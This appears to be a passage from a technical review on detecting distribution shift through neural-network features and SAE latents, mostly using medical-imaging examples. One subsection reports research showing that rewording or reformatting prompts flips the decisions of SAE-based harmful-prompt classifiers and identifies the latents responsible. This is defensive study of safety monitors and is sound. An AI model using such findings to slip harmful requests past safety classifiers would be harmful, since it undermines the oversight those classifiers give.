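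Karmacharya and colleagues warn that this pattern, like a gap between histograms, does not show where the shift begins. The labels may explain part of the pattern. Latents in later layers tended to have more abstract labels, while a label like "stripes" from an early layer can fit almost anything. GPT-5.5 was also told to reject a label only if it was clearly wrong, which favours vague labels.

The same study scored individual images by how closely their latents matched the average for the predicted class. Corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in the earlier layers. So activations in an early layer can shift noticeably even when most of that layer's labels still fit.

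Some mismatch is also inevitable because the SAE learned its latents from ImageNet. The unfamiliar images included chest scans, for which it may have no suitable latent. Because it is a top-k SAE, it still activates the 128 or 384 closest latents, depending on the layer.

### When the autoencoder fails on target data

An SAE fitted to source data is a second model that may also fail after a domain shift. It is trained to reconstruct source activations, and *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) points out that this guarantees nothing about how its latents behave on other data. An SAE can fail even on new combinations of familiar concepts. In a toy example from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), the training data contained concepts 1 and 2 together and concepts 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3 together. The SAE failed to reconstruct inputs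 that combined 1 and 3, even when the researchers trained it with the true values of the concepts.

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, explain the problem geometrically. A layer's activations lie mostly along a limited set of directions, and a domain shift can rotate that set away from the directions the SAE learned. In the simplest case, source activations lie along one line and target activations lie along another. If the lines are 30 degrees apart, projecting the target activations onto the source line loses 25% of their squared length. At 60 degrees, the loss is 75%.

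For many directions, they measure the mismatch as

$$\Delta = \lVert \Pi_T - \Pi_{\text{dec}} \rVert_F ,$$

where $\Pi_T$ projects onto the main directions of the target activations, $\Pi_{\text{dec}}$ projects onto the main directions of the decoder, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. They prove that the avoidable part of the projection loss lies between two fixed multiples of $\Delta^2$, provided the main target directions are distinct enough from the rest.

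The proposed remedy, the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer, requires about 2,000 unlabelled target activation vectors. It rotates the decoder's directions towards those of the target data and then refits them by regression, leaving the network and the encoder unchanged. On prompts designed to make language models state falsehoods, replacing a layer of GPT-2 Small with the SAE's reconstruction changed the model's prediction loss by 0.041 with the original decoder and by 0.002 with the refitted one. For the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the change fell only slightly, from 0.065 to 0.060.

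Rotation alone does not explain the gain. In one test with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input, rotating the decoder without refitting it eliminated the mismatch. But removing the 32 strongest features then changed the model's output less than it had before the rotation, so the explanation was less faithful.

This correction leaves the encoder fixed, so each latent's activations and histogram stay the same, but the latents' apparent effects can change a great deal. For a prompt that GPT-2 should complete with "American", Lim and colleagues measured how much three features favoured nationality words over other words. The total was −0.55 with the original decoder and +1.39 with the refitted one. Latent histograms therefore cannot show whether the SAE still describes the network correctly. Two useful checks are to compare the SAE's reconstruction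 error on held-out source data and on target data, and to compare the histograms of the network's own neurons.

The reconstruction error may not reveal that a label has become too broad. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) examined a latent in the language model Gemma-2-9B labelled "mentions of living rooms". The latent separated English prompts that contained the phrase from those that did not with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who compared its histograms on English and French property listings might wrongly conclude that the French listings did not mention living rooms.

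This was one of eight tests in which the researchers changed the language, names or style of the prompts. In each, they trained one classifier on selected SAE latents and a plain logistic regression on the model's activations. The SAE classifiers often generalised worse. The researchers suspected that some latents reflected incidental patterns in the training data, so they removed the least relevant latents in three of the tests. This raised the score by 0.02 and 0.05 in two tests and lowered it in the third. The gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift, so the main problem seems to be that relevant latents stop responding.

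### Multiplying each shift by its weight

The second thing to establish is whether the output uses the feature. With a linear readout, the change in the average score is exactly

$$\bar a_T - \bar a_S = \sum_d w_d\,\big(\bar z_{T,d} - \bar z_{S,d}\big),$$

where $\bar z_{S,d}$ and $\bar z_{T,d}$ are feature $d$'s average activations on source and target data and $w_d$ is its weight. The formula is exact because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, and the readout's constant term cancels. It needs no target labels.

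| Feature | Change in average activation | Weight | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 0.01 | +0.02 |
| B | +0.2 | 1.5 | +0.30 |
| C | +0.3 | −1.0 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | +0.02 |

Feature A has shifted ten times as far as B but contributes a fifteenth as much. The contributions of B and C cancel on average but may not cancel on every input. Suppose B rises by 0.4 on half the patches and C rises by 0.6 on the other half, which gives the same averages. Ignoring A, half the scores rise by 0.6 and the other half fall by 0.6. Patches with scores close enough to the decision threshold may change class, although the average score has hardly changed.

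Multiplying a feature's shift by its weight also makes shifts comparable across features, because the weight compensates for the scale of the activations. With several classes, the relevant weight is the difference between the feature's weights for two classes, because raising every class score equally doesn't change the prediction.

The formula covers only averages. If a feature's two peaks merge into one with a similar average, as in the earlier example of impulse noise, the feature may no longer separate the classes, even though it contributes almost nothing to the change in the average score. The formula also does not show whether a change is an error, because a tumour score should rise if the target has more tumours. If the readout has several layers, as in the networks of Stacke and colleagues, the formula is no longer exact, because one feature's effect can depend on the others. In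 that case, replacing a feature's target values with source values shows how the feature affects the output.

### Safety classifiers on reworded prompts

Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, apply this decomposition to language models in a setting where they can compare each input before and after the shift. They change how a prompt is presented but not what it requests, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence, wrapping the prompt in a new format or editing its punctuation. They then subtract the original activations from the new ones to get the change in every latent for that prompt.

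In 27 SAEs from eight language models, changes to the context or format consistently produced larger recurring shifts than small edits to words or punctuation did. To see whether such shifts affect a classifier's decisions, Mei and Ma trained linear classifiers to recognise harmful prompts from the SAE latents of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They then froze the classifiers and altered the test prompts. The classifiers still ranked prompts well, but between 4.2% and 9.5% of their decisions changed.

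For each prompt and type of change, the researchers used five altered versions to select about 20 latents that shifted strongly and in the same direction in at least four of the five. They then measured the effect of these latents in ten other versions. The table shows the average size of each selected latent's contribution to the classifier's score.

| Latents selected by | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
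| Large, recurring shifts | 0.240 | 0.370 |
| Largest weights in the classifier | 0.110 | 0.188 |

Choosing latents by weight alone works less well because a latent with a large weight has no effect on the change in score if its activation stays the same. Shift size alone is not enough either, since the average size of the recurring shifts correlated only weakly with how far the classifier's score moved towards the wrong answer. When Mei and Ma multiplied each shift by its weight and summed the signed results, the correlation was 0.92 for Gemma and 0.90 for Llama.

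The starting score also matters, because a score far from the threshold can change a lot without crossing it. Combining the starting score with the sum over all latents ranked prompts with repeated errors above the others about 96% of the time, compared with 86% (Gemma) and 90% (Llama) for the starting score alone. These rankings used the correct labels, which a user with unlabelled target data would not have.

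Mei and Ma also set the selected latents back to their original values inside the classifier, a smaller version of the layer repairs in the previous section. This reversed about 72% of the errors in both models, which shows that a few of the 415 and 862 latents the classifiers used caused most of the errors. The test covers only the added classifiers and does not show that the language models themselves would respond differently to the requests.

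### Masking scanner-related latents in pathology

Witte and colleagues tried removing shifted latents. They used 8,141 prostate tissue samples, each scanned on two machines, so that differences between the paired images came from the scanner. They trained their SAE on images from both machines and averaged each latent's activations over the patches of each image. They then trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from these averages, and ranked the latents by how strongly their weights in the classifier indicated the second scanner.

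They set the highest-ranked latents to zero and trained a new linear classifier to predict whether the cancer would return within five years, using images from the first scanner only. They tested it on images from both scanners and on four more sets from the first scanner in which the tissue or its preparation was changed. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the classifier ranks a patient who relapsed above one who did not, where 50% is chance.

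| Test images | Original features | All SAE latents | 256 masked | 3,500 masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scanner | 68.2 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 69.2 |
| Second scanner | 68.6 | 69.4 | 69.8 | 69.1 |
| Other part of the prostate | 65.4 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 67.7 |
| Thinner slices | 60.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.6 |
| Thicker slices | 58.2 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.6 |
| Longer staining | 61.7 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 62.7 |
| Average of the last four | 61.4 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 62.2 |

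Masking 256 latents made almost no difference. Masking 3,500 of the 3,840 latents raised the average on the four unfamiliar sets to 1.3 percentage points above the unmasked SAE and 0.7 points above the original features. On thinner slices, every version of the SAE did worse than the original features.

The gain from heavy masking is hard to attribute to removing scanner information. Masking 3,500 latents was the best of 13 settings on the same test sets, and masking 1,024 lowered the average. A classifier with only 340 latents might also generalise better simply because it is less able to overfit the training data. Witte and colleagues compared their choice of latents with random masking when measuring how samples cluster by scanner and outcome, but they do not report that comparison for relapse prediction.

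The original features also ranked patients as well on the second scanner (68.6%) as on the first (68.2%), although the relapse classifier was trained only on data from the first. Changing scanners therefore did not worsen the ranking, so masking had no loss to recover. The change shifted many latents, but those with large weights in the relapse classifier mostly had small weights in the scanner classifier, which may be why the shifts did little harm. The predicted probabilities could still have changed, because the ranking stays the same if every patient's score rises equally.

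The images that most activated the scanner-related latents showed that a few of these latents responded to the background, but most responded to the same or similar tissue on both machines. They apparently detect real tissue structures but respond more or less strongly depending on the scanner, so masking them also discards information about the tissue.

Witte and colleagues trained a new relapse classifier after each masking, and each new classifier could learn to use other latents that carry the same information. The results therefore do not show how much the original classifier relied on the masked latents. With paired scans, one could test this directly by keeping the original classifier fixed and multiplying each latent's change between scanners by its weight in that classifier.

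## Histograms that move because the mix of classes has changed

Label shift alone can move a feature's histogram, even if the model responds to tumour and to normal tissue exactly as before. Such shifts are common in medicine. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists season and patient selection among the usual causes of changes in disease rates. It is therefore worth checking whether the mix of classes explains a feature's shift before trying to repair or mask the feature.

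### Splitting a histogram by class

Source labels make it possible to split each feature's source histogram into two class-conditional histograms, one for tumour patches and one for normal patches. If $t$ is the share of tumour patches, the mixture formula from the first section becomes

$$p(z) = t\,p(z \mid \text{tumour}) + (1-t)\,p(z \mid \text{normal}).$$

Suppose the class-conditional histograms are the same in both domains and only the share changes, from $t_S$ to $t_T$. Subtracting the source histogram from the target histogram gives

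$$p_T(z) - p_S(z) = (t_T - t_S)\,\big[\,p(z \mid \text{tumour}) - p(z \mid \text{normal})\,\big].$$

The KS distance between source and target is then the KS distance between the two classes multiplied by $|t_T - t_S|$, and the same holds for the Wasserstein distance. This multiplier is the same for every feature, so the features that separate the classes best shift the most. These are probably also the features the readout relies on most. Sorting features by shift would therefore put the model's most useful features at the top, where they could be mistaken for features that had failed.

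### Two explanations for one firing rate

Suppose a feature that responds to enlarged nuclei is active on 90% of tumour patches and 10% of normal ones. Half the source patches are tumour, so the feature is active on 50% of all source patches. It is active on only 26% of target patches. The table shows two ways this drop could happen.

| | Source | Target with fewer tumours | Target with a weakened feature |
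|---|---|---|---|
| Share of patches that are tumour | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Active on tumour patches | 90% | 90% | 42% |
| Active on normal patches | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Active on all patches | 50% | 26% | 26% |

Without target labels, only the last row is visible. If the only change is that there are fewer tumours, the error rate within each class stays the same, so a model that missed 5% of tumours before still misses 5%. If the feature has weakened, the model may miss many more, depending on how much the readout relies on it.

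A change in the share of tumours could produce any firing rate between 10% and 90% for this one feature, so its rate can rule out a change of mix as the full explanation only if it falls outside that range.

### Checking the mix against other features

Other features can help because a change of mix affects all of them in a predictable way. Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, estimate the target share from the averages of any feature that has different averages in the two classes:

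$$\hat t_T = \frac{\bar z_T - \bar z_{\text{normal}}}{\bar z_{\text{tumour}} - \bar z_{\text{normal}}} .$$

The class averages come from labelled source data, and $\bar z_T$ comes from unlabelled target data. For the nuclei feature, whose activity is recorded as 1 or 0, the estimate is $(0.26-0.10)/(0.90-0.10) = 0.20$, or 20%.

Another feature might respond to crowded cells and be active on 80% of tumour patches and 30% of normal ones, and so on 55% of all source patches. If tumours have fallen to 20% of patches, this feature should be active on 40% of target patches, and the formula again gives a tumour share of 20%. If only the nuclei feature has weakened, the crowding feature will still be active on 55% of target patches, which implies that half of them are tumour. No single tumour share then fits both features, so something other than the mix must have changed.

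With 1,000 independent patches from each domain, these estimates have a standard error of about 2 percentage points for the nuclei feature and 5 for the crowding feature, according to a formula from Vaz and colleagues. At that sample size, estimates of 20% and 50% clearly disagree, but a difference between 20% and 25% could easily be chance. The crowding feature is less precise because its class averages are closer together and its activity varies more within each class. Collecting more target patches helps only up to a point, because the labelled source sample limits the precision of the class averages.

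A method called HDx uses whole histograms and all the features at once. As *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) explains, it builds a histogram of every feature for every class, then finds the class proportions that bring the mixtures closest to the target histograms. For two classes and $D$ features, it chooses $t$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} H\big(t\,h_{d,\text{tumour}} + (1-t)\,h_{d,\text{normal}},\; h_{d,T}\big), \qquad H(p,q)=\sqrt{\sum_b \big(\sqrt{p_b}-\sqrt{q_b}\big)^2},$$

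where each $h$ is a histogram and $H$ is the Hellinger distance. The features whose target histograms are still far from the fitted mixtures are the ones that a change of mix cannot explain.

With too few features, the fit can make the wrong feature look faulty. Suppose the nuclei feature has weakened and its firing rate is 26%, while the crowding feature's is still 55%. A least-squares fit to these two rates gives a tumour share of 28%, which predicts 33% for the nuclei feature and 44% for the crowding feature. The crowding feature is further from its prediction, even though it still works normally. With many features, it is safer to estimate the share from each one separately and take the median. If nine features imply about 50% and one implies 20%, the outlier is easy to see. This works only if most features still respond normally.

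Vaz and colleagues test whether a mismatch is larger than chance would produce. They first find the share that brings the mixture closest to the target distribution, then simulate many datasets from the fitted mixture and see how often the mismatch is at least as large as the real one. Running this test on hundreds of features requires the usual correction for multiple testing.

### When every feature agrees on the wrong mix

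All these methods assume that the class-conditional histograms are stable, and a good fit does not prove that they are. Stability means that tumour patches have the same activation histogram in the target as in the source, and so do normal patches.

Suppose half the target patches are still tumour, but a new scanner blurs the images so that 60% of the tumour patches produce the same distribution of activations as normal tissue. The network therefore treats them as normal. The other 40% produce the same distribution as tumours did before, so 20% of all patches have tumour-like activations and 80% have normal ones. The nuclei feature is active on 26% of patches and the crowding feature on 40%, exactly as if tumours had fallen to 20% of patches. The histograms of all other features, and the joint distribution, also match that case.

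Vaz and colleagues describe an extreme case of this problem, in which one class changes until its histogram matches the other's. Giving the other class a share of 100% then fits the target data perfectly, whatever its true share is. More generally, *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states that assumptions such as label shift or covariate shift cannot be verified without target labels. A good fit therefore shows only that a change of mix is a possible explanation, although a poor fit is good evidence that more than the mix has changed.

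Class-conditional histograms can also change when the mix of subgroups within a class changes, even if the network responds to each kind of patch as before. Suppose the nuclei feature is active on every patch from a large tumour but only half the patches from small clusters of tumour cells. If 80% of the source tumour patches come from large tumours, the feature is active on 90% of source tumour patches. If the target has equal numbers of each kind, that falls to 75%. The model may also miss a larger share of tumour patches in the target, because more of them come from small clusters, which are harder to detect.

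A feature's histogram for the sick class can change even when the overall share of sick patients stays the same. *A generalized approach to label shift* (Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2025) gives an example with equal numbers of patients above and below 40. In the source, 40% of the older patients and 20% of the younger ones have a disease. In the target, 50% of the older patients and 10% of the younger ones do. The overall rate is 30% in both, but older people make up two thirds of the sick patients in the source and five sixths in the target. Any feature that responds differently to older and younger sick patients will therefore have different sick-class histograms in the source and target.

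If the hospital records patients' ages, one can build a separate source histogram for each combination of age group and class. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk assume that these finer histograms are stable and estimate a separate disease rate for each age group. This does not help with subgroups defined by something the hospital did not record, which may include tumour size.

A change in disease rates can change what the typical case looks like. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar. When the whole population moves down the scale, fewer people are above the cut-off, and those who are tend to be closer to it. In this model, a test's sensitivity (the share of sick people it detects) falls as the disease becomes rarer, and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) rises. Both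 can vary by 30%. Class histograms are therefore more likely to stay stable when the classes are clearly distinct than when a cut-off divides them on a continuous scale.

### Black box shift detection

The network's predictions can serve the same purpose as a hidden feature. Lipton and colleagues use them in a method called black box shift detection, which needs only the outputs of a fixed classifier. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $y$ the true one, then under label shift

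$$P_T(\hat y) = \sum_y P_S(\hat y \mid y)\,P_T(y).$$

This is the mixture formula again, with predictions in place of activations. The probabilities $P_S(\hat y \mid y)$ form the confusion matrix $C$, which records how often the classifier gives each answer for each true class. They come from labelled source data that the classifier did not train on. Writing the target's predicted proportions as a list $\mu_{\hat y}$ and its true proportions as $\mu_y$ gives

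$$\mu_{\hat y} = C\,\mu_y, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mu_y = C^{-1}\mu_{\hat y}.$$

In the hypothetical pneumonia example, the share of X-rays flagged rises from 0.1% to 5%. If the classifier flags 60% of pneumonia cases and 0.04% of other patients in held-out source images, the true share of patients with pneumonia is $(5-0.04)/(60-0.04)$, or about 8.3%.

Besides label shift, the estimate requires that every class in the target also occurs in the source and that the matrix $C$ has an inverse. The classifier need not be accurate or well calibrated. With two classes, $C$ has an inverse unless the classifier flags both at the same rate. If the two rates are close, a small error in the predicted proportions causes a large error in the estimate.

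Under these conditions, the predicted proportions change if and only if the true proportions do, so a two-sample test on the outputs also tests for a change of mix. Lipton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits by removing some of the fives from the source data. With half the fives removed, the test on a classifier's outputs detected the change more often than a test on the images.

However, the method assumes label shift and does not confirm it. If the cause were a new X-ray machine that made the classifier flag about 5% of healthy patients, the calculation would still return 8.3%, although only 0.1% had pneumonia. Lipton and colleagues therefore suggest a check that gives each source example the weight $\hat P_T(y)/P_S(y)$ and compares the reweighted source features with the target features. If tumours appear to have fallen from 50% to 20%, each source tumour patch counts as 0.4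 of a patch and each normal patch as 1.6. If only the class mix has changed, any remaining difference should be no larger than sampling noise.

### Identifying the type of shift

Roschewitz and colleagues turned a similar check into an automatic four-step procedure, which they published in full in 2025. It tests a classifier's outputs separately from features produced by a second, self-supervised network, which learned from images without labels.

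1. Compare the source and target outputs with a KS test for each class, and compare the features with a single joint test (MMD). If neither finds a significant difference after correction, report no shift.
2. Estimate the target's class proportions from the classifier's outputs, and resample the source data to match them.
3. Compare the features again. If the difference is no longer significant, report a change of class proportions alone, which they call prevalence shift.
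4. If the features still differ, report covariate shift. If the outputs differed before the resampling but no longer do, report both kinds of shift.

The experiments used three kinds of medical image. PadChest contains chest X-rays taken in Spain on two scanners, and the task was to detect pneumonia. EMBED contains American mammograms from six scanners, and the task was to sort breast density into four classes. The third dataset combined photographs of the retina from the United States, India and France, and the task was to detect diabetic eye disease. The experiments varied the proportions of classes, scanners, sites or sexes by changing which images were included.

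Outputs and features each detected different shifts well. The table gives the detection rates for PadChest with 1,000 target images, which Roschewitz and colleagues reported in their reply to reviewers.

| What the test used | Pneumonia from 4% to 20% | Women from 51% to 25% | One scanner from 42% to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs | 100% | 5% | 75% |
| Self-supervised features | 65% | 100% | 100% |

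A detection rate of 5% is what chance alone would produce, so the outputs showed no sign of the change in the proportion of women. They did respond to the change of scanners.

With 500 target images, or 250 examinations for the mammograms, the procedure correctly identified 91% of pure prevalence shifts and 87% of pure covariate shifts. It correctly identified 75% of shifts that combined a change in the proportion of women with a change in prevalence. In a longer version of the study, which adds another set of chest X-rays, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000.

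These figures may be better than a hospital could expect. The researchers simulated prevalence shift by drawing more or fewer images of each class from the same collection, so the class-conditional histograms were stable by design. The scanner shifts in PadChest changed only the balance between two scanners that were already in the source data. With an entirely new scanner, the estimate in step 2 would come from a classifier that might be failing. If the scanner changed the outputs in the same way as an increase in disease, resampling to the mistaken estimate could make the outputs match, and the procedure would wrongly identify a prevalence shift. Step 3 also treats a non-significant difference as no difference, so it could miss a real covariate shift when the sample is small.

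A reviewer asked how, without target labels, one can distinguish a change in labels from a model that generalises poorly. Roschewitz and colleagues agreed that outputs alone are insufficient and answered that the separate image features supply the missing information. This helps only if those features respond to whatever changed. The procedure also does not distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, and it has no category for a change in the rule linking features to labels.

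The self-supervised features also come from a different model than the classifier being diagnosed. Roschewitz and colleagues found that the classifier's own last-layer features were less sensitive than self-supervised features to subtle covariate shifts, probably because training for one task discards information that the task does not need. A shift that appears only in the self-supervised features shows that the images have changed, but the change may not affect the classifier.

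### Effects on accuracy and calibration

Even if the model treats each class as before, its overall accuracy changes with the mix, because accuracy is an average over classes:

$$\text{accuracy}_T = \sum_y P_T(y)\,P(\hat y = y \mid y).$$

In the bell-curve example from the first section, the classifier misses about 54% of tumours and wrongly flags about 2% of normal patches. That is why its overall error rose from 7% to 28% when tumours went from 10% to 50% of patches. If tumours made up 2% of patches, the overall error would be 3%. Overall accuracy can therefore change a lot even when the network behaves the same way on each class.

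Calibration also suffers, because the predicted probabilities still reflect the old class proportions. Under label shift, the correct new probability is

$$P_T(y \mid x) = \frac{P_S(y \mid x)\,P_T(y)/P_S(y)}{\sum_{k} P_S(k \mid x)\,P_T(k)/P_S(k)} .$$

When the share of tumour patches rises from 10% to 50%, the odds of tumour increase ninefold. A patch with a predicted probability of 20% now has a 69% chance of being tumour. The best decision threshold on the original predicted probabilities falls from 50% to 10%, and using it reduces the error from 28% to 16% without changing any hidden feature.

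*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) examined 30 medical classification tasks and found that ignoring a change in class proportions can seriously harm calibration, decision thresholds and performance estimates. It also found that the new proportions can be estimated reliably from unlabelled data, and proposed using them to adjust the classifier.

The same adjustment does harm if the mix has not changed. In the nuclei example, someone who concludes that tumours have fallen from 50% to 20% would divide the odds of tumour by four. But if the true cause is a weakened feature, the model is already scoring many tumours too low. A tumour that still scores 70% would drop to 37%, and the model would classify it as normal.

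## Failures that leave the histograms unchanged

A change in the class mix can shift many histograms even when the network responds to each class as before. A model can also start giving wrong answers while every histogram stays the same. This can happen when features keep their individual distributions but stop occurring together, or when they respond to inputs as before but their relationship to the correct label changes.

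### Features that no longer occur together

In the earlier example, two features are each active on half the inputs, always together on source data and never together on target data. Suppose one responds to crowded cells and the other to enlarged nuclei, and a tumour classifier predicts "tumour" only when both are active.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding feature active | 50% | 50% |
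| Nuclei feature active | 50% | 50% |
| Both active | 50% | 0% |
| Model answers "tumour" | 50% | 0% |

If half the target patches contain tumour, the model misses all of them, yet neither feature's histogram has moved.

*Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) studies the same problem in sensor networks. An attacker who controls one sensor can replay its readings from an earlier day. The sensor's histogram then looks normal, but its readings no longer agree with those of nearby sensors. The paper simulates this attack by shuffling one column of the data table, which keeps the values but changes their rows.

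An image classifier's accuracy can fall to chance without changing the histogram of any feature. This would happen if the activations of each feature were shuffled across images, independently of the other features. Each image would then have a mix of activations from unrelated images, so the predictions would have nothing to do with the labels, and accuracy with ten equally common classes would be 10%. A new scanner is unlikely to have such a drastic effect, but it could break some of the relationships between features.

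The easiest check is a histogram of the model's output, because the output combines the features. In the tumour example, the share of "tumour" answers falls from 50% to zero. Fewer tumours could also cause this, but then both features would be active less often too. If the output histogram changes but the feature histograms do not, the relationships between the features must have changed.

The output covers only the combinations that the readout uses. A broader check compares the correlation between every pair of features in the two domains, which means 130,816 pairs for a layer with 512 features. In the tumour example, the correlation goes from 1 to −1, which even a small sample would reveal. Weaker changes need more data. For roughly bell-shaped activations and a Bonferroni correction, a correlation of zero on source data would have to reach about 0.62 on target data to be significant with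 100 independent inputs per domain, or 0.22 with 1,000. Sparse latents need far more data because they are rarely active together. Two unrelated latents that are each active on 2% of inputs are both active on only about 4 inputs in 10,000.

Comparing pairs of features can still miss a shift. Suppose three features are each active half the time. The number of active features is always odd on source data and always even on target data, with the four possible combinations equally common in each domain. Any two of the features are independent in both domains, so every pairwise comparison matches. But an output that requires all three features to be active occurs on 25% of source examples and no target examples. Checking every group of three among the same 512 features would take 22 million comparisons.

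Kulinski and colleagues instead test each feature's distribution given the values of all the others. When the crowding feature is active, the nuclei feature is always active on source data and never on target data, so this test would flag both. They estimate these conditional distributions in two ways:

- **Nearest neighbours.** For a given input, find the source and target inputs whose other features are most similar, and compare the remaining feature. With many features, even the nearest neighbours can be far away. This method was slow and did relatively poorly in their experiments.
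- **A density model.** Fit a formula for the joint distribution to each domain, and compare how the logarithm of the density changes as each feature changes. One pass gives a result for every feature, but the result is only as good as the formula. A multivariate bell curve, for instance, records only averages and pairwise relationships, so it would miss the three-feature example.

With enough data, a flexible domain classifier can also detect all of these changes.

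Reducing each input to a single score can still hide a shift. In *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) prove that if different inputs can have the same score, then different collections of inputs can produce exactly the same histogram of that score. For example, a nuclei feature might equal 5 on some tumour cells and on some immune cells. Replacing those tumour cells with those immune cells changes the data but not the histogram. In their experiments with small photographs, standard scores separated shifted images from source images well, but the scores for different kinds of shift overlapped heavily.

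### When the features stay the same but the labels do not

Suppose the source data consists of equal numbers of red threes and green sevens, while the target data consists of green threes and red sevens. A model can classify every source image correctly using colour alone.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Red images | Threes | Sevens |
| Green images | Sevens | Threes |
| Model answers "three" | 50% | 50% |
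| Accuracy | 100% | 0% |

If the model's features respond only to colour, their joint distribution is the same in both domains, and so is the distribution of outputs. No comparison of this network's activations could detect the swap, however much data it used. A second network that responds to shape could detect it, because red sevens appear only in the target images.

The rule for labelling images has not changed, because a red seven is still a seven. This is therefore covariate shift in the images, and the target contains images that never occur in the source. It is concept shift in the features, because red goes with threes in the source and with sevens in the target.

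Sarkar, Groth and colleagues (2023) tested a ten-colour version of this example using *Deephys*, a program for comparing neurons between two datasets. It displays the images that most activate each neuron in each dataset, and the neurons most active on a chosen image or on images that the model confuses. The researchers gave each digit in MNIST its own colour and trained a small network with 50 neurons in its last hidden layer. They made three target sets. Permuted Colored MNIST reassigns the same ten colours among the digits, Arbitrary Colored MNIST uses new colours, and Drifted Colored MNIST adds a constant to every original colour.

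They measured two things for each neuron, both based on its average activation for each class, $\bar z_{S,c}$ on source data and $\bar z_{T,c}$ on target data:

$$\text{novelty} = \max_c \bar z_{S,c} - \max_c \bar z_{T,c}, \qquad \text{spuriousness} = 1 - |\rho| .$$

The novelty score is high if no target class activates the neuron as strongly as the source class that activated it most, and only positive values are kept. In the spurious score, $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the neuron's class averages in the two datasets, so the score is high if the neuron responds to different classes in the target data.

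The researchers ran the same comparison on photographs. The ImageNet rows below are for a ResNet-18.

| Trained on | Target images | Novelty | Spuriousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Same colours, reassigned | Low | High |
| Colored MNIST | New colours | High | Medium |
| Colored MNIST | Slightly altered colours | Very low | Very low |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, similar photographs | Low | Low |
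| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, similar photographs | Low | Low |
| ImageNet | Sketches | Medium | High |
| ImageNet | Photographs in painted styles | High | Somewhat lower than for sketches |

The case of the reassigned colours resembles the two-digit example, since the neurons still respond strongly but to the wrong digits. Without labels, the comparison can even point to the wrong neurons. *Deephys* also reports the ratio of a neuron's highest target activation to its highest source activation, which needs no labels. This ratio was 91% and 84% for two neurons that responded to colour, and 71% for one that responded to shape. Someone looking for the largest change would have suspected the shape neuron, although it was still responding to the right thing.

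Both scores need target labels because they average over the true classes. If they used predicted classes, a neuron that detects red in the two-digit example would have the same average activation for predicted threes in both domains, and the scores would not flag it.

Even with labels, the spurious score cannot distinguish a complete reversal in a neuron's ranking of the classes from no change, because it uses the absolute value of $\rho$. A complete reversal gives $\rho = -1$ and a score of zero, the same score as for no change. With only two classes, the score is always zero unless the neuron's averages are tied. Using $1-\rho$ would avoid this problem.

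The ResNet-18 classified a sketch of brain coral as wool, and its most active neurons were ones that responded to wool in photographs. It classified a sketch of a football as honeycomb for a similar reason. These neurons were active at levels that photographs also produce, so their activations alone would not have identified the mistakes.

CIFAR-10.2 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and its images were collected in a similar way. The neurons responded to almost the same things in both datasets, but accuracy was about ten points lower on CIFAR-10.2. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the drop to mislabelled and difficult images, which they found by looking at pairs of classes that the model confused, such as planes and dogs. They don't say how many of these images there are, so it is unclear how much of the drop the images explain.

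If 5% of the labels were wrong, a model that was right on 95% of the images would appear to be right on only about 90%. Its true accuracy would not have fallen, and no activation could reveal the wrong labels. Difficult images, by contrast, would cause real errors and might change the activations in ways that these two scores miss.

### Hallucination directions in language models

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement by a language model. Researchers often detect hallucinations by looking for a direction in the model's activations that separates them from factual statements. An input's position along that direction is a single number, so it can serve as a feature with its own histogram.

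Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, computed such directions for three language models with seven to eight billion parameters, using three datasets of questions and dialogues. They gave the models ready-made factual and hallucinated answers, recorded the activations at the last token, and subtracted the average for factual answers from the average for hallucinated ones to get the direction.

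Within a dataset, a hallucinated answer lay further along this direction than a factual one about 83% of the time. With the direction removed, a classifier that used all the activations did no better than chance. The directions from different datasets were nearly perpendicular. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.12, compared with 0.013 for random directions. The directions from two halves of one dataset, split by topic, had a similarity of 0.85, which suggests that directions differ between datasets because the datasets contain different kinds of hallucination.

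Low similarity between the old and new datasets' directions can make a detector nearly useless. Along a dataset's own direction, the averages for factual and hallucinated answers were about 1.5 standard deviations apart. If the activations vary equally in both directions, a similarity of 0.12 reduces this gap to 0.18 standard deviations, enough to rank only about 55% of factual-hallucinated pairs correctly. A histogram along the old direction might look normal on the new dataset even though activations in that direction barely distinguish hallucinated answers from factual ones. Computing the new direction requires knowing which of the new answers are hallucinated.

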